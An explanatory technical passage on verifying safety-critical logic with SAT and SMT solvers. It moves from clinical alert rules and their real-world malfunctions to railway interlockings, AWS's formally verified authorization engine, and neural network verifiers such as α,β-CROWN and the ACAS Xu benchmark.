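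The repair is to put the rules in order, so that the first one that applies decides the dose, and to add a default of the full dose for everyone else. Both queries are unsat with the order R1, R2, R3, but they are also unsat with R2 first. Putting R2 first gives the patient with kidney function of 25 and a severe infection the full dose instead of half, which risks an overdose because their kidneys clear the drug slowly. The half dose risks undertreating a dangerous infection. A solver cannot determine which order is medically right, because the formulas don't describe how a dose affects a patient.

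The default also hides gaps. Once it exists, something always applies, so the gap query will be unsat however many cases the experts forgot. It's better to run that query without the default and have an expert look at the patients the default would catch. Patients whose kidney function nobody has measured are easy to overlook. If the engine treats an unknown condition as false, neither R1 nor R3 applies to them, and those without a severe infection get the full dose by default. The query won't reveal this problem if the formula assigns every patient a kidney function value. A safer default would be to give no dose and call a doctor.

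### Testing on past cases: the MYCIN evaluation

A rule base can be free of structural faults and still give bad advice, so its developers also need to compare its answers with those of experts. MYCIN's developers first tried this on blood infections, but the specialists knew which advice came from the program and disagreed about the best treatment. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) describes a second study, which was blinded.

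A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult past cases of meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists, a research fellow, a junior doctor and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The treatment each patient had actually received was added as a tenth prescription for each case. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one of the prescribers was a computer.

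| Prescriber | "Acceptable" ratings, out of 80 | Cases acceptable to most raters, out of 10 | Cases in which treatment missed a treatable cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated Stanford specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Junior doctor | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Lowest-rated Stanford specialist | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
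| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN scored highest, but it beat the best specialist by only two ratings out of 80, and the test covered only ten cases. This is good evidence that it prescribed about as well as specialists, but not that it prescribed better. Even the top score was only 65%. In one case, four raters would have prescribed penicillin, as MYCIN did, and the other four rejected that prescription because they wanted a second drug as well. When experts disagree this much, a test on past cases can show that a rule base falls within the range of expert opinion, but not that it is right.

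MYCIN never went into routine use, and its accuracy does not seem to have been the reason. The usual explanation is that it was impractical for doctors to type in answers to its questions. Yu and colleagues had left open whether doctors would accept the program, how it would affect patients, what it would cost and what its legal implications were. ONCOCIN's designers paid more attention to the doctors who would use it. In *An Expert System for Oncology Protocol Management*, Shortliffe, Scott and colleagues describe a separate program, the Interviewer, that handled the terminal and the interaction with doctors.

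Hospital rule systems now take most of their facts directly from electronic records, so staff don't have to type them in. But the rules then depend on codes and software that other people can change.

### How deployed rules fail

In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (2016), Wright, Hickman and colleagues investigated four failures at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. They discovered the first by accident in February 2013, when Wright tried to show an alert in a demonstration and it did not appear. The alert reminded doctors to test the thyroid function of patients who had taken the heart drug amiodarone for at least a year. In November 2009, the drug's internal code had changed from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the rule. The alert still fired for patients already taking the drug, whose records kept the old code, so the total number of alerts fell only gradually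 as new patients replaced them. The team estimated from the normal trend that 9,774 alerts had gone missing, although one patient can account for many alerts.

The team then plotted how often each of the hospital's 201 active alerts had fired. A reminder to test two-year-olds for lead had stopped for 850 days, and an estimated 176,708 alerts had failed to fire. Someone, probably by mistake, had added conditions on gender and smoking status without specifying which values should match, and the software treated such conditions as always false. The manual change log had no record of the edit, and a bug had spoiled the automatic log, so the team had to restore old backup tapes to find out what had happened.

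A structural check could have caught the lead fault, because a solver would show that no child could ever trigger the rule. The amiodarone rule was logically sound and nobody had edited it, so checking the rules against each other would not have found the fault.

In the other two failures, there were too many alerts. In the first, a software upgrade that included some code cleanup produced about 859,000 extra alerts, and the record of a healthy two-month-old boy filled with reminders, including one for a mammogram. In the second, a drug-classification service restarted with a database fault and stopped classifying any drug as an antiplatelet, a type of drug that prevents clots. As a result, an alert recommended antiplatelets for heart patients already taking them for 19 days. Users complained about both problems almost at once, though nobody had complained about the missing alerts.

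Wright and colleagues also surveyed 29 chief medical information officers, the doctors in charge of hospital software. Twenty-seven had seen at least one malfunction, and about two-thirds saw one at least every year. While 24 had learned of malfunctions from users' reports, only nine had found any through ongoing testing. None was totally confident of catching every malfunction before it reached users. The sample was a small group of volunteers from a mailing list, so it shows that the Boston hospital was not unusual but cannot give a reliable rate of malfunctions.

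The best figures for a fault rate come from a commercial record system. Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues, in *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, examined 226 alert rules over five years and found 21 suspicious changes in firing in 8,300 alert-months. If all were real faults, a hospital with 200 alerts could expect one about every two months. Logic errors in individual conditions seem rarer. Wright, Aaron and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Detection of Boolean Logic Errors in Clinical Decision Support Statements*, ran a logic-simplifying program on 260,698 statements from nine healthcare organisations and found errors in 209, although they looked for only three kinds of error.

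Recent studies report similar problems. *Applying an Empirical Taxonomy to Alert Malfunctions in a Pragmatic Trial* (2025) describes eight malfunctions in one alert for patients with kidney disease and high blood pressure. Most were mistakes in the alert's concept or construction, and the team traced the causes mainly through clinicians' feedback and patients' charts. *Leveraging 10 Days of Alert Malfunction* (2026) describes an alert that several committees had helped to develop at an organisation with well-established procedures. It fired 1,866 times in five days, clinicians dismissed it 91% of the time, and the organisation withdrew it within ten days.

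A rule can also become wrong because the world has changed. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, reviewed about 1,500 alerts at the Mayo Clinic that interrupt staff until they respond. One of them warns that a patient's isolation precautions do not match the infection. In April 2023, staff suddenly began to override it far more often. Technical staff found no logical error and no recent change to the alert, and the clinic's panel of more than thirty experts was unfamiliar with it. But the clinic had just stopped requiring everyone to wear masks against COVID-19, and the alert was going to bedside nurses who considered such surveillance outside their job.

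### Keeping the rules correct

After any change, someone should retest all the rules, including those nobody meant to touch. At the Boston hospital, whoever edited the lead rule probably meant to edit another one and tested only that. *Increasing Complexity in Rule-Based Clinical Decision Support* describes a system for managing several symptoms at once, whose developers generated hundreds of test cases with expected recommendations so they could rerun the whole set whenever the logic changed. Wright and colleagues recommend that someone other than the rule's author run such tests on the live system, after major software upgrades as well as rule changes. They also want tools that show which rules a change of code would affect.

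Monitoring has to catch alerts that fire too rarely as well as those that fire too often. The lead alert should have fired about 208 times a day, so a simple warning about an unusually low count would have exposed the fault quickly. A slow decline like that of the amiodarone alert is harder to see in a graph. To catch one, a hospital could run a made-up patient record through the system every day, with the drug's current code and a start date more than a year ago, and check that the alert appears.

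Each rule also needs an owner who knows why it exists and can retire it. Al Wahsh and colleagues found that eleven alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides, and that staff overrode even the remaining alerts about 75% of the time. Frequent poor alerts make it easier to miss a good one. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, cites a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported a greater loss of vigilance than those who received fewer than ten. The evidence is partly self-reported and does not establish cause. However, one clinician interviewed for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (2026) considered false alarms tolerable when the danger was serious.

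### Rule-based and learned alerts compared

One way to reduce the number of alerts is to learn from past data which prescriptions are unusual. In the most direct comparison, Sheba Medical Center in Israel tried a learning system called MedAware alongside its older rules. According to *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* (2026), MedAware produced almost 100 times fewer alerts than the rules, and its alerts were five times more clinically relevant and caused over eight times as many prescribing changes.

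These figures are weaker evidence for learning than they appear. If the last one is a rate per alert, the old rules still caused about twelve times as many changes in total, because they raised far more alerts. The comparison also omits how many dangerous prescriptions each system missed, which matters most for safety. At two medical centres in Boston, the existing system would not have raised 68.2% of MedAware's alerts, so the two methods partly find different problems.

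*Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* (2025) reports that MedGuard, another learning system, raised alerts on 2.28% of 438,596 prescriptions and that doctors accepted 56.55% of the alerts. Published override rates for rule-based systems range from 46.2% to 96.2%, but those come from other hospitals with different patients and drugs.

*A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System* (Jeong, Heo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks prescriptions for blood thinners in three South Korean hospitals. It has 1,173 rules and a model trained on past cases to predict when a pharmacist would step in, and either can raise an alert. Pilot testing showed that 84 of 667 alerts were technically wrong, and it exposed faults such as the use of outdated laboratory results. The team revised nine rules and added six.

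In the final tests, the system raised 522 alerts on 1,880 prescriptions and flagged all 120 prescriptions that pharmacists had to act on. The rules raised 381 of the alerts and the model 156, with some overlap, but the study was not meant to compare them. The tests lasted only one to five days at a time, and Jeong and colleagues warn against reading too much into the absence of missed cases. The model needs upkeep too. At one hospital it raised a larger share of the alerts, probably because more laboratory results were missing, and the team expects that it may need recalibrating for each new hospital.

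## Putting a safety question to a solver

Unlike a dosing rule, which handles each patient separately, many safety-relevant components have a state that changes over time, such as which signals are green, and the danger may come from a sequence of events. To put a safety question about such a system to a solver, an engineer chooses variables, writes formulas for how the system moves from one state to the next, adds the negation of the safety property and asks for a solution.

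### A railway junction

Suppose two railway routes, A and B, share one section of track. Each route has a signal at its entrance, and a controller updates both signals in steps. Six true-or-false variables describe one step:

- reqA and reqB: a signaller has requested route A or route B.
- gA and gB: the route's signal is green before the step.
- gA′ and gB′: the route's signal is green after the step.

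A signal that is not green is red. Under the controller's rules, each signal turns green if its route is requested and the other signal is not green:

gA′ = reqA ∧ ¬gB

gB′ = reqB ∧ ¬gA

The safety property is that the two signals are never green together. To find a violation, the engineer queries the solver with both rules plus gA′ ∧ gB′. The solver returns "sat" and one solution, in which reqA and reqB are true while gA and gB are false, meaning that both requests arrived while both signals were red. Each rule depends only on the other signal's old colour, so both signals turn green. Someone who tested the junction by requesting one route at a time would never see this violation.

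The engineer gives route A priority by adding a condition to the second rule:

gB′ = reqB ∧ ¬gA ∧ ¬gA′

The same query is now unsat, because gB′ can be true only if gA′ is false. The answer covers all 16 combinations of requests and old colours, so if both signals start red, they will never be green together.

Engineers use the same method for questions unrelated to trains. *{log}* (Cristiá, Capozucca and Rossi, 2025) describes a solver for formulas about sets. One example is the claim that if set A lies inside set B, then the smallest number in B is no larger than the smallest in A. The user negates the claim and asks the solver for two sets that satisfy the negation. The solver returns "no", which proves the claim for all finite sets of integers.

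### The requirement that nobody wrote down

The junction is still dangerous. The table shows a run that obeys both rules. A train enters the section during a step if its signal was green before the step.

| Step | Route requested | Signal A | Signal B | On the shared section |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | A | red | red | nothing |
| 1 | none | green | red | nothing |
| 2 | B | red | red | A's train |
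| 3 | none | red | green | A's train |
| 4 | none | red | red | both trains |

A's signal returns to red while A's train is still on the section, and then B's train gets a green signal. The trains collide even though the property the solver proved holds at every step. None of the six variables records where a train is, so no query using them could have revealed the problem.

*Why does it fail?* (Eriksson, 2026) gives four conditions for a safe route: the system has reserved it for a train, its points (the movable rails that send a train left or right) are in the correct position, no train occupies any part of it, and no other reserved route overlaps it. The junction rules left out the condition that no train occupies the route.

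To add it, the engineer needs two more variables. Let oA mean that a train from route A is on the shared section, and oB the same for route B. The formulas also have to describe how trains move. A train can be on the section after a step only if it was there before or had a green signal:

oA′ → oA ∨ gA

oB′ → oB ∨ gB

Both signal rules now also require an empty section:

gA′ = reqA ∧ ¬gB ∧ ¬oA ∧ ¬oB

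gB′ = reqB ∧ ¬gA ∧ ¬gA′ ∧ ¬oA ∧ ¬oB

The new safety property is that oA and oB are never true together.

### Bounded checking and induction

The collision in the table takes four steps, so a query about one step from the starting state would not find it. In bounded model checking, the engineer makes a separate copy of the variables for each step and uses the rules to link each copy to the next. The engineer then fixes the starting state, here two red signals and an empty section, and asks the solver whether a collision occurs within k steps. With six variables per step, a hundred steps of the junction require only about 600 variables.

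For the old signal rules, which ignore occupied track, the query is unsat for k = 3 but sat for k = 4, and the solution is a run like the one in the table. An engineer who stopped at three steps would have missed the collision. For the repaired rules, the query is unsat for every k the engineer tries, but longer runs remain unchecked.

Induction covers runs of every length with two queries. In the base query, the solver searches for a starting state that violates the property. In the step query, it searches for a state that satisfies the property but can lead, in one step, to a state that violates it. If both queries are unsat, no run violates the property.

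With the repaired rules, the step query is unexpectedly sat. The solver might return a state in which A's train is on the section while B's signal is green, followed by a collision. The controller never reaches that state, but the query allows it because its only assumption is that no collision has happened yet. The solution shows that this assumption is too weak for the proof and is not evidence of danger.

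One remedy is to prove a stronger property. The engineer adds that the signals are never green together, and that neither signal is green while the other route's train is on the section. The combined property is true at the start and its step query is unsat, so the two trains never meet, however long the junction runs. Finding such additions can take ingenuity. The other remedy, k-induction, takes less. Its step query assumes k collision-free states in a row instead of one. For this junction k = 2 is enough, because no state leads to one where A's train is on the section and B's signal is green.

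### How the solver finds the answer

A SAT solver works on clauses. A clause is a list of variables or negated variables joined by "or", and every clause has to be true. The first rule of the original junction, gA′ = reqA ∧ ¬gB, becomes three clauses:

- ¬gA′ ∨ reqA
- ¬gA′ ∨ ¬gB
- gA′ ∨ ¬reqA ∨ gB

The first query also contained the single-entry clause gA′, so gA′ must be true. The first clause above can then hold only if reqA is true, and the second only if gB is false. Both steps use propagation, the rule that a clause's last entry must be true once all the others are false, and this rule alone is enough to solve the first query.

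The step query for the combined property takes more work. A collision after the step means that oA′ and oB′ are true, so the movement rules give clauses 1 and 2. The assumptions about the state before the step give the other four clauses.

1. oA ∨ gA
2. oB ∨ gB
3. ¬oA ∨ ¬oB
4. ¬oA ∨ ¬gB
5. ¬gA ∨ ¬oB
6. ¬gA ∨ ¬gB

No clause forces a value yet, so the solver has to guess. The search then goes as follows:

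- **Decision.** The solver sets oA to true.
- **Propagation.** Clause 3 makes oB false, and clause 4 makes gB false.
- **Conflict.** Clause 2 needs oB or gB to be true, and both are false.
- **Clause learning.** The solver traces the conflict back to its cause. Clauses 3 and 4 show that oA excludes both of the values that clause 2 needs, so oA can never be true. The solver adds ¬oA as a new clause and undoes the decision.

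Now clause 1 forces gA to be true, clauses 5 and 6 make oB and gB false, and clause 2 fails again. This time the solver has no decision left to undo, so it answers "unsat".

The learned clause follows from the original ones, so it stays valid for the rest of the search. Here it rules out half of all the settings. In a formula with a hundred thousand variables, a learned clause keeps the solver from repeating the same contradiction under countless other combinations of choices. Solvers can also write these clauses out as a certificate.

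An SMT solver is more convenient when a rule involves numbers. Suppose a train approaching signal A may be too close to stop when the signal turns red, and needs up to 90 seconds to run through the section. The engineer makes B wait until t, the time since A turned red, is at least 120 seconds. For a SAT solver, the engineer would have to encode the timer as individual bits. An SMT solver accepts "t ≥ 120" for B's rule and "t < 90" for the train still being in the section, and finds that they contradict each other.

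SMT solvers also accept statements that begin "for every". A railway has a fixed number of signals, so Eriksson can replace "for every signal" with one copy of the formula per signal and use a SAT solver. This is impossible for the statements about "every text string" or "every list" that programs need, because there is no limit to the number of strings or lists. According to Donaldson, SMT solvers handle such statements by using heuristics to choose particular instances to try, and they may miss the one that the proof requires.

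### Railway interlockings

The real counterpart of the junction controller is an interlocking, the system that controls a railway's signals and points so that a train gets a green signal only when its route is safe. *A History of Formal Methods in Railways* (ter Beek, Fantechi and colleagues, 2026) dates the first published attempts to check interlockings automatically to the 1990s. They covered only small stretches of railway, because the number of states explodes as the network grows. Bounded checking combined with induction, run on SAT solvers, made it feasible to check larger stations because it avoids exploring every state. It also helps that most properties depend on only a small part of the track.

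The Paris metro was an early user. Behnia, Mammar and colleagues proved that an existing interlocking on line 3bis allowed no collisions or derailments (*Industrialising A Proof-based Verification Approach Of Computerised Interlocking Systems*, 2008). They first had to restate those properties in terms of the control system's inputs and outputs. The Paris transport operator, RATP, evaluated formal verification alongside conventional testing on that line in 2009 and later used it on lines 1, 4, 8 and 12. Interlocking projects for the Stockholm metro, New York City Transit and Canadian Pacific have used a tool from the same supplier.

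The most detailed figures come from SafeCap, a British tool. Iliasov, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *Industrial-Strength Verification of Solid State Interlocking Programs*, report that it had checked 26 interlockings on UK main lines within two years. SafeCap uses induction, with a purpose-built prover in place of a general solver. For each safety property and each way the interlocking can update its state, the prover must show that the update preserves the property. With about 50 properties and 10,000 updates, that makes about half a million small proofs for an interlocking with around 2²⁰⁰⁰ potentially reachable states.

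The prover fails on fewer than one in 10,000 of the provable claims, so an engineer might have to look at up to about 50 such false alarms. A run takes minutes, while manual checking or testing takes weeks. In six trials, SafeCap consistently found the known errors, including some that people had planted. The other 20 interlockings belonged to live projects.

A signalling expert has to sort SafeCap's findings, because not every violation it reports is an error. Some are deliberate, such as letting one train approach another so that they can couple. Others are what Iliasov and colleagues call vulnerabilities, where only a rule elsewhere in the data prevents the dangerous combination. An engineer who later edited that rule could make an accident possible without knowing it. In 2021 SafeCap still supplemented manual checks and tests, and its developers were preparing the safety case for replacing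 some of them.

Iliasov and colleagues consider it "almost hopeless" to prove that trains never collide in the strictest sense, because drivers sometimes misjudge their braking and pass a red signal, trains differ in how fast they stop, and two trains may have to share a platform. SafeCap checks signalling principles that experts designed to keep the risk acceptable, such as leaving a stretch of clear track beyond a red signal. A proof that trains never collide, like the one for line 3bis, must depend on assumptions about how trains and drivers behave.

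When a check fails, it can be hard to see why. Eriksson takes a correct interlocking and deletes the condition that a certain track must be clear from the rule for signal 21. The solver then finds a state with signal 21 green and the track occupied. The cause is obvious in this small example, but a counterexample from a real station typically has thousands or even millions of values. Eriksson's method works backwards through the definitions: the signal shows green, but the route behind it is not safe because it is not empty, and one particular track sensor reports a train there. The engineer can then look for that sensor in the signal's rule and see that it is missing. The method also produces two lines of explanation that don't reveal the fault, and only someone who understands the railway can discard them.

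### Amazon's authorization engine

Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud-computing business, has applied SMT solving to its authorization engine, which runs more than a billion times a second. Customers write policies about who may do what with their data, and the engine decides whether each request complies. By 2019 the engineers found it increasingly hard to be sure that a change to the engine would not alter decisions for existing customers. Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues spent four years building a verified replacement, which they describe in *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* (2025).

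They wrote it in Dafny, a programming language that lets programmers include a specification in the code. Dafny's verifier turns the claim that the code meets its specification into formulas and passes them to an SMT solver. The core of the specification is a short rule. A request is allowed if at least one applicable policy allows it and none denies it. Otherwise, it is denied, even if no policy applies.

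The specification could be simple because it did not have to be fast. For example, policies can contain patterns such as "photo-*.jpg". Checking a match by the specification's definition takes exponential time in the worst case. The implementation takes time proportional to the square of the text's length, and the solver-backed proof shows that the two give the same result for every pattern and text. The implementation has 2,751 lines, and the specification and proofs have 11,570. Another 1,557 lines describe how the standard Java libraries behave, and the proof assumes these descriptions are correct.

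The team had to check the specification separately, because the new engine had to reproduce a ten-year-old program that nobody had ever specified. They proved 52 general properties of the specification, such as that a denial always overrides a permission. They also ran an early version against the old engine on generated requests and found 13 differences. Then they ran the finished engine in production alongside the old one, without using its answers, and found seven more mismatches, all caused by faults in the specification. One mismatch affected some real requests because the team had dropped milliseconds from dates to simplify the proofs. They had reasoned that milliseconds could not matter in a worldwide system where a policy change takes seconds to spread.

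The final version agreed with the old engine on 10¹⁵ requests, which is at most about twelve days of traffic. AWS switched over in early 2024 without incident, and the new engine is three times as fast. This is partly because of the proofs, which let the team optimise the code aggressively and use the verifier to confirm that no decision had changed. None of the optimisations made during the production trial caused a mismatch. But the team found the seven faults in the specification only because they could compare the new engine with the old one, and a team building something new would have no old engine to compare with.

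### What goes wrong and how it shows

Four problems are common enough that anyone who relies on a solver's result should ask about them.

| Problem | What the engineer sees | What to try |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vacuous proof | "Unsat", often surprisingly fast | Remove the negated property; the rest should be sat |
| Wrong or missing assumption | An impossible counterexample, or an "unsat" that hides an accident | Have someone who knows the machine review every assumption |
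| Time-out | "Unknown", or no answer | Split the problem, or simplify the model |
| Instability | A proof fails after an unrelated edit | Rerun with different random seeds |

A proof is vacuous if it succeeds for a reason that has nothing to do with safety. If someone adds to the junction formulas the assumption that one of the two signals is always green, this contradicts the starting state, in which both are red. Every query that includes the starting state then becomes unsat, including the one about collisions. A subtler case is a system that is safe because it does nothing. Eriksson notes that an interlocking that kept its signal red forever would pass verification, although it would be useless. To catch such problems, an engineer can check that the solver finds runs that ought to be possible, such as one in which both trains get through. The engineer can also plant an error by deleting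 ¬gA′ from B's rule. If the query about two green signals is still unsat, something is wrong with the formulas.

If the engineer leaves out a true assumption, the solver may return a situation that cannot happen. Eriksson, for example, has to state that a set of points cannot be in the left and right positions at once, because logic alone does not rule this out. Such omissions are annoying but visible in the solver's output. A false assumption is worse, because it removes real accidents from the search. The check of the repaired junction assumes that trains enter only on green, so it leaves out cases where a driver passes a red signal.

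A whole requirement can also go unchecked because each of two teams assumes the other has checked it. SafeCap does only part of the checking that an interlocking's site-specific data needs, and that data is only part of the signalling system. *Configurable Interlocking Verification* (Iliasov, Taylor et al., 2025) proposes giving each set of properties a named scope, so that nobody assumes the tool has checked something it has not.

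A time-out doesn't show whether a violation exists, though a team under pressure may be tempted to read "no violation found" as "no violation". Solvers can still fail on interlocking problems. In a set of benchmarks from *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026), the baseline solver solved neither of two validation problems about bounded railway scenarios, and versions specialised for such problems did no better. It is also hard to predict what will make a solver faster. In *Metamorphic Testing for Floating-Point Performance Issues in SMT Solvers*, Abbasi and Darulova (2026) rewrote formulas about computer arithmetic into simpler ones with the same meaning and timed four solvers on both versions. On one formula from a real Java program, Z3 was 22% faster with the simpler version, but another solver, Bitwuzla, took 40% longer. In the worst case, simplifying a formula made Z3 33.4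 times slower.

Instability has the same cause. Renaming a variable or reordering the assumptions does not change what a formula means, but it can change which instances the solver tries first, and a proof that used to take seconds may then fail. Donaldson adds that the failure gives the engineer little idea of what to change. At AWS, it reached the point where most changes to the authorization engine or its tools broke at least one proof, which delayed deployment by up to 14 days.

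The AWS team measured the problem by running each proof with several random seeds and comparing how much work the solver did. A large spread marked a proof as brittle. They then rewrote the worst proofs to leave less for the solver to find, mainly by hiding definitions that a given step did not need. In the module that handles text, this lengthened the proofs from 300 lines to 1,100, but across the project the number of brittle conditions fell from 41 to 4. Any sound but incomplete tool takes up engineers' time in this way, and they may be tempted to switch off a check that keeps failing for no good reason.

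## Using a solver to verify a neural network

An engineer can check a trained neural network the same way as the railway junction, by translating it into constraints and searching for an input that violates a safety property. Neural network verifiers are tools built for this, and they try to prove that the property holds for every input in a chosen region.

### A network as constraints

After training, a network's weights are fixed numbers. Each unit computes a weighted sum z of its inputs plus an offset, which is an ordinary linear equation. Most of the networks in this section then apply a function called ReLU, which returns z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. A ReLU unit is therefore either active, with output z, or inactive, with output 0. If h is the unit's output, the constraint is

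(z ≥ 0 ∧ h = z) ∨ (z ≤ 0 ∧ h = 0)

One example is a network with one input x between −1 and 1, two hidden units h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(−x), and the output y = h₁ + h₂. The engineer wants to prove that y is never more than 1.

The quickest attempt uses interval bounds, which track only the smallest and largest value each unit can take. Both h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too weak, because it allows both units to be 1 at once, which would require x to be both 1 and −1.

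Splitting on the sign of x gives the proof:

- If x ≥ 0, then h₁ = x and h₂ = 0, so y = x, which is at most 1.
- If x ≤ 0, then h₁ = 0 and h₂ = −x, so y = −x, which is also at most 1.

Within each case every constraint is linear, and standard methods solve linear constraints quickly. The difficulty is the number of cases, since a network with n units has up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive units, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. The 2017 paper on Reluplex, an early verifier, proved that the problem is NP-complete (recounted in Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026, *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*). SAT is also NP-complete, and every known complete method for solving it takes exponential time in the worst case.

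### Pruning the cases with bounds

Verifiers avoid most of the cases by first computing bounds on each unit's sum z. If the bounds show that z is positive throughout the region, the unit is always active and needs no split. A unit whose sum is always negative needs no split either. If 280 of 300 units are settled this way, at most 2²⁰ combinations remain, or about a million.

Interval bounds get looser with every layer because they lose track of how units depend on one another. A method called CROWN keeps track by bounding each unsettled unit with straight lines. If z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

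ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

In the example, l is −1 and u is 1 for both units, so h₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2 and h₂ ≤ (1 − x)/2. Adding these bounds cancels x and gives y ≤ 1, which proves the property without any split.

For the lower bound, the verifier can use any line λz with a slope λ between 0 and 1, and the slope affects how tight the bound on y is. A slope of 1 for h₁ and 0 for h₂ gives y ≥ x, which allows y to be as low as −1. Equal slopes give y ≥ 0, and 0 is the true minimum. An extension called α-CROWN tunes the slopes automatically to get the tightest bound.

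If the bounds are still too loose, the verifier uses a method called branch and bound. It splits one unsettled unit into its active and inactive cases, recomputes the bounds in each, and repeats. Once the bounds prove the property in one branch, the verifier can stop splitting that branch. A verifier that never splits is still sound but incomplete, so it sometimes returns "unknown". The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, evaluates thousands of branches at once on a graphics processor. Another tool, NeuralSAT, uses clause learning, a technique from SAT solvers, to rule out combinations of active and inactive units that cannot occur.

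### From Reluplex to today's tools: ACAS Xu

The field's standard test case is ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It took its advice from very large lookup tables, and researchers trained 45 small networks to reproduce the tables in far less memory. Each network has 300 ReLU units and about 13,000 parameters, so at four bytes per parameter all 45 fit into less than 2.5 megabytes. Each takes five inputs that describe the positions, headings and speeds of the two aircraft, and gives a score to each of five possible outputs, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side. The system chooses the advice with the lowest score.

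A network trained to imitate a table can match the table's entries and still be wrong between them. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues checked ten properties using Reluplex, an SMT solver extended to handle ReLU. One property was that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. Reluplex solved the linear equations while letting some units temporarily violate the ReLU rule. It then repaired those units one by one, and split a unit into two cases only if it kept needing repair. The checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

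Marabou succeeded Reluplex. Version 2.0 adds up how far each unit is from obeying the ReLU rule and tries to reduce the total to zero. If the engineer asks whether the small network above can output 1.1, setting x = 1, h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0.1 gives the right sum, but h₂ should be 0, so the total violation is 0.1. A setting with a total of zero would be a genuine counterexample. Here no setting gets below 0.1, but the tool still needs case splits because a search that gets stuck above zero does not prove that zero is unreachable.

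The ACAS Xu benchmark is now easy for the best verification tools. Four of its ten properties apply to all 45 networks and six apply to one network each, which makes 186 questions. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools answered all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per question. The property held in 139 cases and failed in 47. Even SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool that never splits a question into subproblems, answered 92. Some of the progress since 2017 comes from faster hardware. Each property covers only a single piece of advice, so proving them all would not establish that two aircraft stay apart over a whole encounter.

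### The 2026 competition

The main track of the 2026 competition had 3,373 questions about 467 networks, and the organisers ran 13 tools on cloud machines of equal cost. The winner, α,β-CROWN, answered 94% of the questions. Vibecheck came second with 92%. Its developers had an AI coding agent, Claude Code, write it over two months. SuperSimple answered 46%. The table shows how the best tool did on some sets of questions.

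| Network's task | Parameters per network | Questions | Answered by the best tool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advising aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 186 |
| Predicting the remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 62 | 62 |
| Classifying small images, with a short time limit | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 180 | 152 |
| Classifying small images into 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 160 |
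| Generating a road image and estimating the distance to a car in it | 500,000 to 68 million | 21 | 20 |

An engineer cannot use these shares to predict how a tool will do on their own network. Participants vote on which sets of questions belong in the main track, and the people who propose a set often remove questions that a simple method can answer. A large parameter count also does not always make a question hard. The networks that generate road images are large but have only five inputs, so the region to search is small. The largest network in the competition, an image classifier called VGGNet-16, has 138 million parameters, but some of the questions about it allow only one pixel to change.

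Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues report results for such networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. One network classified 84% of the test images correctly. For 66%, a verifier could also prove that the answer stayed correct if every pixel changed by up to 2 steps on the 255-step brightness scale. For changes of up to 8 steps, a network trained for that range classified 57% correctly and 35% provably so. A set of 60 verification questions about networks trained this way was among the hardest sets. It was weighted towards questions that are slow to answer, and the best tool answered 38.

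The organisers do not know the right answer to most questions in advance, so they settle disagreements by checking counterexamples, much as the first SAT competitions did. A tool must supply a counterexample with any violation it reports. If the violation is real, any tool that reported a proof loses 150 points, while a correct answer earns 10. Eight of the 13 tools had at least one answer rejected in the main track. Vibecheck had none, and neither did PyRAT, which came third. α,β-CROWN had one, nnenum 58 and NeuralSAT 94. Agate had 955, which its developer partly blames on a last-minute bug in the code that wrote out its counterexamples.

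These counts combine wrong answers with missing or invalid counterexamples, so they do not give the rate of false proofs. They also leave out any false proof for which no other tool found a counterexample. Sets of questions with known answers help catch such proofs, and the organisers would eventually like tools to back each proof with a certificate.

### Why a proof can fail for the deployed program

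In earlier competitions, a counterexample could miss the specification by a small amount and still count, so two tools could give opposite answers and both be marked right. In 2026 the input had to meet the specification exactly. The organisers computed the output with one fixed version of the software because the same network can give slightly different outputs on different systems.

Verifiers usually reason about real numbers, but computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which a program adds them can change the result. In the common 32-bit format, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, so calculating 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right gives 0, while 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1. With 64-bit numbers, both orders give 1. A unit in a network may add up hundreds of terms, and the order depends on the hardware, the software library and even how many inputs the program processes together.

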